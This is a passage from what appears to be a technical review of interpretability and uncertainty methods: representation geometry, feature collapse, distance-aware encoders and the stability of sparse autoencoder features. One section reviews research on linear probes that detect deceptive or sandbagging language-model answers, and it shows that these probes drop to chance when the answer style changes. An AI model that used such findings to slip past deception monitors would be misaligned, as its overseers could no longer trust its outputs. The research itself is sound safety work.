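The representations of language models also stretch in places, even though the models learn to predict text rather than to sort inputs into labelled categories. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) examined six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged each number's representation over four sentences, and measured the distances between these averages at every layer.

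Two formulas for these distances were then compared with the real ones. The first uses only the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second adds a bonus of 1 when one number has a single digit and the other has two. In all six models, the second formula ranked the distances better at every layer in the main analysis. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers. Cacioli repeated the test at 100 and at several other places, with these results:

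| Where the bonus applies | Change in rank correlation due to the bonus |
| --- | --- |
| Between 9 and 10 | 0.023 to 0.087 |
| At 15 (control) | Negative in all six models |
| Between 99 and 100 | 0.162 to 0.476 |
| At 150 (control) | 0.012 to 0.042 |
| Between cold and hot, at about 22 °C | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| At 43 °C (control) | −0.065 to −0.054 |
| Among invented words in a stated order | 0.004 to 0.017 |

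The controls make it unlikely that the bonus would improve the fit no matter where it was placed. But the larger change at 100 doesn't show that the gap there is proportionally larger. For that test, Cacioli used numbers from 70 to 130, whose logarithms differ by at most 0.62, so the bonus outweighs every other difference. By contrast, the logarithms of numbers between 4 and 20 differ by up to 1.61.

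Cacioli attributes the stretching to the way numbers are written. Four of the six models split "10" into more tokens than "9". The two Llama models use one token for each and still showed the effect, so a change in the written characters seems to be enough. Only Gemma and Qwen placed the boundary at or near 10 when Cacioli asked the models to sort numbers by digit count. A model's representation can therefore have a gap between two categories even when the model can't sort inputs into them.

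The null result for hot and cold fits this explanation, because 21 and 23 have the same written format. The result is weaker evidence that meaning has no effect. In four of the six models, the bonus worsened the fit less at 22 degrees than at 43, and in Qwen the difference was considerable (−0.009 against −0.063). The temperatures also ran from −20 to 100, so "cold" included numbers with a minus sign, and such format changes within one category could hide a small gap between hot and cold.

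Another of Cacioli's experiments bears on whether later layers use the distances that an analyst measures. Cacioli pushed the representations in one Llama model along the direction that separates one-digit from longer numbers. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger by 0.62 logits. At layer 16, where the two groups were much more clearly separated, the change was only 0.02 logits. The result comes from a single model, but it suggests that an analyst who chooses a layer for its clear geometry can't assume that the rest of the network relies on that geometry.

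### Borderline cases in a stretched space

Suppose five vessels change in even steps from a clear cup to a clear bowl, and a judge labeled the first three as cups. Before training, the network's representations of the vessels are evenly spaced. The network then learns the two categories so well that F_code equals F_cat. As a result, each vessel's representation moves to 2 · arcsin(√P), where P is the probability that people call the vessel a bowl.

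| Vessel | P | Position before training | Position after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 2.50 | 2.87 |

If vessels up to 0.5 apart count as similar, vessels 3 and 4 are in the boundary region before training. After training, vessel 3 is similar only to itself. The boundary region is empty and vessel 3 is "certainly" a cup, although half of all people would still call it a bowl.

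A Gaussian process probe whose kernel depends on distance would make a different mistake. If its examples were the other four vessels, vessel 3 would now be farther from all of them, so the probe would report a shortage of evidence when the real problem is that people disagree about the vessel. The probe would report ambiguity instead only after the analyst had collected many judgments of vessels like this one.

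The same stretching makes borderline vessels easier to rank, because small differences between them stand out from the noise. It is a problem only for methods that interpret distance as a degree of likeness. An analyst can measure the stretching using inputs whose spacing is known, such as Cacioli's numbers, but not from the activations alone. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal point out that the same responses could come from an evenly spaced series and units that are more sensitive near the boundary, or from a stretched series and units that are equally sensitive everywhere.

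How much this stretching matters for vague concepts is unclear. Most evidence for it comes from categories with definite labels, such as digits, or with a definite change in written form. The only vague pair tested here, hot and cold, showed no clear gap. A network trained on yes-or-no labels for "cup" might isolate borderline vessels, while a language model trained only on text might not.

### Inputs that the encoder merges

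An encoder can also give different inputs the same representation. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a classifier may learn to discard much of its input because a few features are enough to predict the training labels. Unfamiliar inputs can then have the same representations as familiar ones, a problem known as feature collapse.

If an encoder gives two inputs the same representation, no method that uses only that representation can tell them apart. Let e be the encoder and m any calculation that uses only its output, such as a probe's score, a posterior variance, a credal interval or a conformal label set. If e(x) = e(x′), then m(e(x)) = m(e(x′)). Suppose a network has learned only about cups and bowls, and it gives a kettle exactly the same representation as a typical cup. The kettle then gets the same score as the cup, with the same certainty.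 *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) makes the same point about methods that look for representations in low-density regions, since inputs with the same representation have the same density.

Mapping two inputs to nearly the same representation is almost as bad as mapping them to the same one. If the two representations are 0.001 apart, and the method's output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the two outputs differ by at most 0.002.

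Conflicting labels can reveal some cases where the network has merged different kinds of input, as they did for the wide vessels with a handle. This works only for differences that someone has labelled, but feature collapse matters most for kinds of input that nobody thought to collect.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much a network can ignore without making any errors on ordinary data. They trained a network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. Its accuracy was 100 percent, yet in some planes they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. The network was reversible, so it kept the information about radius, but in activations that the final classifier ignored. A second classifier trained on those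 activations did not ignore the same changes.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained a reversible network on ImageNet photographs. They combined its 1,000 class outputs for one photograph with the activations from another that are not used for classification, and ran the network backwards to get an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. They attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards the network for predicting the label but not for taking every relevant feature into account.

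Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched directly for near mergers in ordinary networks. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural image. They call the result a model metamer, after colours that differ physically but look the same to people. In two experiments with about twenty people each, participants sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6 percent of the time. Many of the metamers matched at the last layers looked like noise. Participants' accuracy on last-layer metamers fell nearly to chance for all ten networks tested, although each network gave its metamers the same labels as the originals.

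Feather and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns to label images correctly despite small changes designed to cause errors. This made the metamers more recognizable, but those from late layers were still much less recognizable than natural images.

Noise that matches a dog will rarely appear among a probe's inputs, so metamers don't show how often mergers occur in practice. The search method also affects which metamers are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to explore what late layers of standard networks are insensitive to, and other networks recognized the resulting images far more often than they recognized metamers.

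### Language models keep prompts distinct

Language models seem not to give two different prompts exactly the same representation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer language model with random starting weights, two different prompts have zero probability of getting the same representation at their last token, both before and after training. They also compared all 5 billion or so pairs of 100,000 prompts and found no match in any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

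This means that exact indiscernibility groups no prompts together. The result is more encouraging for probes, since any difference between two prompts leaves some trace in the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues even recovered whole prompts from the activations at one layer. But their algorithm runs the network on candidate words until the activations match, which a linear probe or a smooth kernel cannot do. These give nearly the same score to two prompts with nearly the same representation. So the differences a probe misses in a language model depend on the distances between representations, which the network's outputs alone don't determine.

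### Training an encoder to preserve distances

One remedy is to train the encoder to keep different inputs apart. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced distance awareness as a condition for good uncertainty estimates, and combined such an encoder with a Gaussian process output.

The usual technique suits networks made of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) sets out the guarantee. Suppose that the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most a fraction α of the distance between those inputs, with α below 1. If the original inputs are a distance d apart, then after n blocks:

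(1 − α)^n · d ≤ distance between representations ≤ (1 + α)^n · d

Spectral normalization enforces the condition by limiting how much each layer's weights can stretch any vector. The lower bound prevents different inputs from getting the same representation, but it weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5, the bound allows two representations to be as close as one sixteenth of d after four blocks, and about a thousandth of d after ten.

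Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested spectral normalization in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs from 13 real data sets and generated new target values from known kinds of random function, so they could calculate how uncertain a learner should be about each input. Then they retrained eight types of neural network with spectral normalization, and again with a strong penalty on large weights as a control.

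Spectral normalization raised the measure of local distance preservation by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.01 for the control. For the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's representation, the rank correlation between reported and correct epistemic uncertainty rose by 0.10 to 0.11, and the control's gain was at most half of that. Methods based on disagreement between networks did not improve. These results are good evidence that preserving distances helps, beyond the general benefit of smaller weights. But the task was to predict numbers from tables, with networks of at most four blocks, so the result may not carry over to concepts in large image networks.

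Preserving distances also helps only when unfamiliar inputs are far from the familiar ones. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether red wines received higher uncertainty, then repeated the test with red and white wines matched for distance from the training data. The table shows how often a random red wine received higher uncertainty than a random white one.

| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
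| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the training data | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Spectrally normalized network with a Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble of networks | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The last row confirms that the matched wines still differed in their combinations of features. The distance-preserving network barely detected these differences. The ensemble did better but still ranked a third of the pairs wrongly.

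Choosing which distance to preserve is a further problem for images. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) notes that the approach depends on the choice of metric. The simplest metric compares images pixel by pixel. Shifting a pattern of black and white stripes sideways by one stripe width turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, while replacing the stripes with plain grey changes each pixel by only half as much. By this measure, a striped shirt is more like a grey one than like the same shirt shifted by one stripe. Preserving pixel distances therefore gives the representation a fixed scale, but that scale is poorly suited to the concept "striped".

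Results for images are also modest so far. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) describes a network that learned five categories of everyday images and was then tested on separating them from photographs of house numbers. Adding spectral normalization and a residual connection raised the score of an ensemble of output layers from 0.544 to 0.628, where 0.5 is chance. Even with these changes, a measure that used no labels generally rated the house numbers as more familiar than the images from the learned categories.

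Other recent versions avoid part of the problem. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) limits how much the layers added on top of a vision transformer can stretch distances, and assumes that pre-training has kept the transformer from merging inputs. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) optionally appends the raw input to the representation. This prevents exact mergers, but a probe could then find a concept in the raw input that the encoder had lost, so the probe's boundary would no longer describe the network. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) lists reversible networks as another way to preserve distances. These also preserve all the information in the input, but Jacobsen and colleagues' classifier did not use the radius of a sphere even though its network was reversible.

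### Uncertainty about the encoder's weights

The other remedy treats the encoder itself as uncertain. In principle, an analyst gives a probability to every possible set of encoder weights, as Bayesian logistic regression does for a probe's weights, and averages the predictions. In practice, researchers usually train several networks from different random starting points, or switch off random units in one network and compare the results. The analyst fits a probe to each encoder and compares scores, since the activations of different encoders have no common scale. The uncertainty then has two parts:

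total variance = average variance within each encoder + variance of the mean scores between encoders

Suppose four encoders have learned about cups and bowls, and three of them merge kettles with cups. Probes on those three give a kettle a score of 0.95 for "cup", while the probe on the fourth gives 0.15. Each probe's own variance is only 0.001, but the variance between the encoders is 0.12, so a method that uses only one encoder misses nearly all the uncertainty. The five heads that Mukherjee and colleagues trained on one frozen encoder would miss it too.

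This works to the extent that encoders differ in which inputs they merge, and there is some evidence that they do. Feather and colleagues found that people recognized a network's metamers best when other networks also recognized them, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generated images to match the late-layer activations of several networks at once, and the results could look natural and recognizable. So when one network represents an image of noise the same way as an image of a dog, another network will often classify the noise differently.

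Networks trained on the same data can still fail to separate the same inputs. If predicting the training labels never requires telling kettles from cups, every encoder may merge them. Ensembles also have no general advantage over distance-preserving networks. In the wine experiment, ensembles detected the matched red wines better, but their uncertainty among the white wines followed the correct values much less closely.

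The variance between encoders is also hard to use for interpretability, because it describes networks that training could have produced. A researcher who wants to know where one network's boundary for "cup" lies already knows that network's weights. If other encoders separate kettles from cups, she learns that grouping them together is an accident of this network, but kettles are still on the "cup" side of its boundary.

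## Whether the same concept reappears in another training run or data set

The researcher in the kettle example could compare probes on different encoders because people supplied the labels. Every probe learned "cup" from the same drawings, so the spread of the scores measured doubt about where one boundary lies. Many features that researchers study have no such labels. An algorithm finds them in the activations, and a person works out afterwards what each one responds to. Researchers then don't know whether a second training run would find the same feature, or where its boundary would fall if it did.

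Suppose one run produces a feature for vessels with handles and another produces one for vessels that hold hot drinks. Averaging their boundaries gives a boundary that neither run learned. Before averaging, a researcher has to establish which features correspond across the runs, and some may have no counterpart.

### Finding features and matching them

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation a as a sum of a few learned directions:

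z = TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc computes one value for each feature. In the TopK version, the autoencoder keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its value. Training adjusts both matrices until the reconstruction is close to a. In one typical case, a representation has 768 activations, the dictionary has 16,384 features, and 64 of them are active for each input.

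A feature's boundary separates the inputs on which it is active from the rest. With TopK, this boundary also depends on the other features. When k is 64, for example, a feature with a value of 2.0 is active only if fewer than 64 other features have higher values. Two runs can therefore learn the same direction for a feature but different boundaries.

The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run has no relation to feature 12 in another. Researchers instead match features by the cosine of the angle between their directions. Some take the nearest direction in the other dictionary, and others use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees, usually counts as a match. Such a match is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions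 rarely have a cosine above 0.1.

### How many features reappear

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30 percent of their features. Those trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42 percent. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear explanations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

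An overlap between two runs doesn't show whether some features always reappear or all of them reappear some of the time. To find out, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They took one run as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its features:

p_i = (number of other runs with a direction whose cosine with feature i is at least 0.7) / 95

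The features' average probability of reappearing was about 0.75, but relatively few features were close to that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
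| Average share of tokens on which a feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations that contain the word "substring" | 11% | 39% |
| Explanations that contain the word "phrase" | 32% | 4% |

A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tro", while a typical stable one responds to phrases like "no longer". Longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8 percent.

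The 0.75 average and the 30 percent for Llama are not directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder and decoder directions to match the same counterpart, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The networks and dictionary sizes also differed. Both teams trained every autoencoder on the same data in the same order, so fully independent runs might agree less.

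Unstable features also matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features from the reconstruction, and then sets of unstable features four times as large. Removing the unstable features hardly changed reconstruction quality and only slightly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Unstable features are active less often (0.18, compared with 0.44 for stable ones), but removing four times as many more than made up for this, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference.

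A researcher with only one autoencoder can estimate which features would reappear. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did this for Pythia 70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, using six statistics from a single run, such as how often a feature is active. Their classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87 percent of the time. It worked almost as well on larger Pythia models and less well on GPT-2. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbours reappeared more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

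### Two descriptions of one plane

A feature can fail to reappear even when both runs have found the same structure. Suppose a representation has two activations, and the inputs are spread evenly around a circle. Run A learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. An autoencoder needs three directions to reach every point in the plane, rather than two, because feature values can't be negative. The table gives the values that reproduce three of the inputs exactly.

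| Input at | Run A (0°, 120°, 240°) | Run B (60°, 180°, 300°) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 30° | 1.15, 0.58, 0 | 1.15, 0, 0.58 |
| 60° | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Both runs represent the whole plane with at most two features active at a time. But each direction in A is 60 degrees from the nearest one in B, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature counts as matched. The boundaries also differ. The 0-degree feature in A is active for inputs between −120 and 120 degrees, and the 60-degree feature in B is active between −60 and 180. Averaging these two directions gives 30 degrees, which neither run uses. More inputs of the same kind would not favour either run, because rotating the circle by 60 degrees turns A into B and leaves the data unchanged.

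The tie breaks if the inputs lie only at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Run A then needs one active feature per input and B needs two, so an autoencoder limited to one must learn A's directions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a general theorem of this kind to argue that features can be recovered. Under the theorem, every run must find the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the features, if the reconstruction is exact, the data are varied enough, and no two different sets of k active values give the same activations. Because the theorem allows negative values, the last condition requires any 2k directions to be linearly independent. A plane has at most two linearly independent directions, so the condition can hold there only for k = 1.

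Gerasimov and colleagues tested the failing case with artificial data. They built representations with 32 activations, each combining eight of 100 known features. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25, although the space they spanned was much more similar across runs than expected by chance.

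In GPT-2, the directions that best summarised one run's unstable features summarised those of other runs about equally well, which suggests that the runs divide up a shared region differently. But the unstable features spread over 59 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions, measured by effective rank (compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones), and two subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that other mechanisms may produce some of the instability.

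A shared region could also create false matches. If a dictionary had eight evenly spaced directions in a plane, every direction in that plane would be within 22.5 degrees of one of them, so a cosine test would match any of them. This might explain why crowded features seem so stable. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched features were active. The median correlation between a stable feature and its best match was 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. This is strong evidence that most of the stable features they found are the same feature in each run.

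The agreement is weaker over whole dictionaries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, paired all the features of TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M and found an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But of the 40 features active in each run on the same input, only about 23 were active in both, an overlap of 0.40 when divided by the number active in either. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different features. Anyone averaging boundaries therefore has to compare which inputs activate the features as well as the features' directions.

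### Attempts to make runs agree

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, link the encoder and decoder more tightly. An ordinary autoencoder learns the two directions of each feature separately, and for many features they end up nearly at right angles. Aligned training forces their inner product to be 1. If u is the decoder direction and v a freely trained vector, the encoder direction is:

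w = v + ((1 − v · u) / ‖u‖²) · u

Multiplying out w · u gives 1 for any v. The constraint leaves fewer ways for two runs to differ, and on the language model Gemma 2 2B it made their dictionaries more similar throughout training. It also nearly eliminated features that are never active. But it cannot break a tie like the one in the plane, because rotating every direction by 60 degrees leaves the inner products unchanged.

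Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool features from several runs. They remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probability, and briefly train an autoencoder that starts from these. With enough runs, the resulting autoencoder had few unstable features and reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly better on two standard tests of interpretability and slightly worse on two others. But the extra runs take a lot of compute, and some of the features became less reproducible again during the final training. Pooling also discards features that only one run found, even if they have a clear meaning.

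A third repair, the archetypal dictionary, uses a clustering algorithm to find typical representations in the data, called centroids, and requires each feature to be close to a weighted average of them. Its developers reported much better agreement between runs. Both runs began with the same centroids as their features, so their dictionaries were identical before training, and *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that this produced the agreement.

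To separate the two effects, they gave ordinary autoencoders the same shared start. The table shows the average distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between matched features after training, so lower values mean closer agreement.

| Type of dictionary and start | Image network | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
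| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start improved agreement more without the archetypal constraint than with it. When both types started at random in a longer run on the language model, the distance fell to 0.17 for ordinary dictionaries and 0.35 for archetypal ones. Brzozowski and Chung are promoting a rival method, and they tested only one layer of one language model and pictures of rabbits in one image network. Still, the comparison is direct, and the objection is sound in principle, because agreement is evidence about the data only if the runs start from different points. Two runs in the plane would also agree if both started at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, but those directions would be as arbitrary as before.

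### Deception probes in other styles

Labels remove the need to match concepts between runs, but they may not determine which concept a probe learns. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear probes on four Gemma 3 models to detect deceptive answers. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to lie. On new questions of the same kind, the probes ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one at least 99.8 percent of the time.

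Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang and sarcasm. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average ranking score fell to 0.485, about the same as guessing. When Kumar trained new probes on the plain answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four, the average was 0.983.

The second experiment also used a different layer, so the training data did not produce the whole recovery. The table gives the average scores for the same four test styles.

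| Training answers | Layer | Ranking score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain only | 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain only | 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain and four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the gain came with the change of layer, so Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data alone caused the collapse is too strong. Varied training still removed more than three quarters of the remaining errors at layer 34. The plain answers were also a poor basis for choosing a layer, since the best layer ranged from 9 to 61 out of 62 when Kumar resampled them.

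The probes may have learned to detect the instruction to lie rather than deception itself. In 29 to 41 percent of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probe for the largest model scored 0.998 on these cases and 1.000 on actual lies, so it probably detected the instruction. In the training data, "deceptive" and "told to deceive" have nearly the same examples, and the labels do not distinguish the two. More questions of the same kind would locate the boundary more precisely but would not show which of the two concepts it belongs to.

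Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that narrow data can contain a direction that transfers even though training doesn't select it. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. On reports about insider trading, an ordinary probe scored 0.706. They then found the 100 directions along which the activations for the role-playing data varied most, and used labelled reports to choose about 15 of them. A probe trained on the role-playing data using only those 15 or so directions scored 0.929 on held-out reports. When a language model instead chose the directions from descriptions of what they encoded, without labelled reports, the probe scored 0.881. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the same method only raised the score from 0.606 to 0.662.

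There is also evidence that deception probes can transfer widely. *Rift* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference points, so that networks with different scales can be compared. A probe built on one model family detected deception in two others, and probes also transferred between languages. However, the models were small, and they were again instructed to lie, so the probes may have detected a response to the instruction.

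### Uncertainty estimates fitted on narrow data

A Bayesian probe can in principle show that its data don't separate two concepts, but whether it does depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose one activation is 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers, and a second records tone. The training data are 100 curt lies and 100 chatty honest answers. The probe has no constant term, and each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The next input is a chatty lie.

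| Activation for tone | Probability that the chatty lie is deceptive |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (curt) or −1 (chatty) | 0.50 |
| 3 (curt) or −3 (chatty) | About 0.05 |

In the first case, the probe is appropriately uncertain. In the second, it is wrong with high confidence because it relies mostly on tone, which has a large activation and so needs only a small weight to fit the labels. More training answers of the same kind would not correct this. Resampling them would not reveal the problem either, because tone would match the labels in every sample. A conformal threshold calibrated on these answers would lose its guarantee on chatty lies.

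Kumar measured how well the probes ranked answers but not how confident the probes were, so it is unknown whether the real probes failed in this way. The experiment does show that a probe can score almost perfectly on narrow data and perform at chance on other data. An uncertainty estimate fitted on plain answers covers only uncertainty about the boundary among plain answers, so a researcher has to vary the style to learn how much the boundary depends on it.

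### Real units or useful descriptions

Researchers disagree about what the instability of features means. Some hold that a network has a definite set of features, which autoencoders recover imperfectly. Song and colleagues defend the aim of finding this set, and report an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features of TopK autoencoders trained on a language model. But many features could still have failed to match, since the average would also be about 0.80 if 70 percent matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.40. Their theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, while the GPT-2 autoencoders explained about 89 percent of the variance.

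A control by Gerasimov and colleagues provides better evidence for this view. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Stable features therefore seem to reflect something GPT-2 learned. Automatic explanations of features from the random network could still score highly, so a plausible explanation is not evidence that a feature is real.

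On the other view, an autoencoder gives one useful description among several. Paulo and Belrose favour this view, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for it in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They found that language models represent some concepts, such as temperature, age and the days of the week, along curves or curved surfaces. An autoencoder can cover a curve with features that each respond to one stretch of it. One run might have features for 0 to 10 degrees and 10 to 20, and another for 5 to 15 and 15 to 25. Both would be accurate, but the boundary at 10 degrees would be a product of the method.

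*PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve equations in physics. Autoencoders trained with different seeds learned dictionaries whose average cosine similarity to each other was only about 0.35. But when the researchers retrained the networks themselves, their measure of the concentration of causally important features stayed stable. Some conclusions may therefore hold even when the individual features change between runs.

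Nelson and colleagues object that if two autoencoders imply different mechanisms, they can't both be right. The objection is convincing if the later layers respond to particular directions. In the plane, a later layer that responded only to inputs near 0 degrees would give run A's first feature a role that no single feature in run B has. If the later layers used only the position in the plane, there would be no fact about which run had found the real features. Whether a feature reappears can't distinguish these cases, because that depends on the autoencoder's training as well as on the network. Researchers would have to change the activations along each candidate direction and check whether the network responds distinctively to one of them. Lim and colleagues note that their matched features have not yet passed such a test.

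Whether a concept reappears may depend on the feature. If a feature reappears in nearly every run and is active on the same inputs, the spread of its boundaries is a reasonable estimate of uncertainty about one concept. When features instead divide a shared region differently in each run, the runs may have only that region in common, and an average boundary would not correspond to anything in the network.
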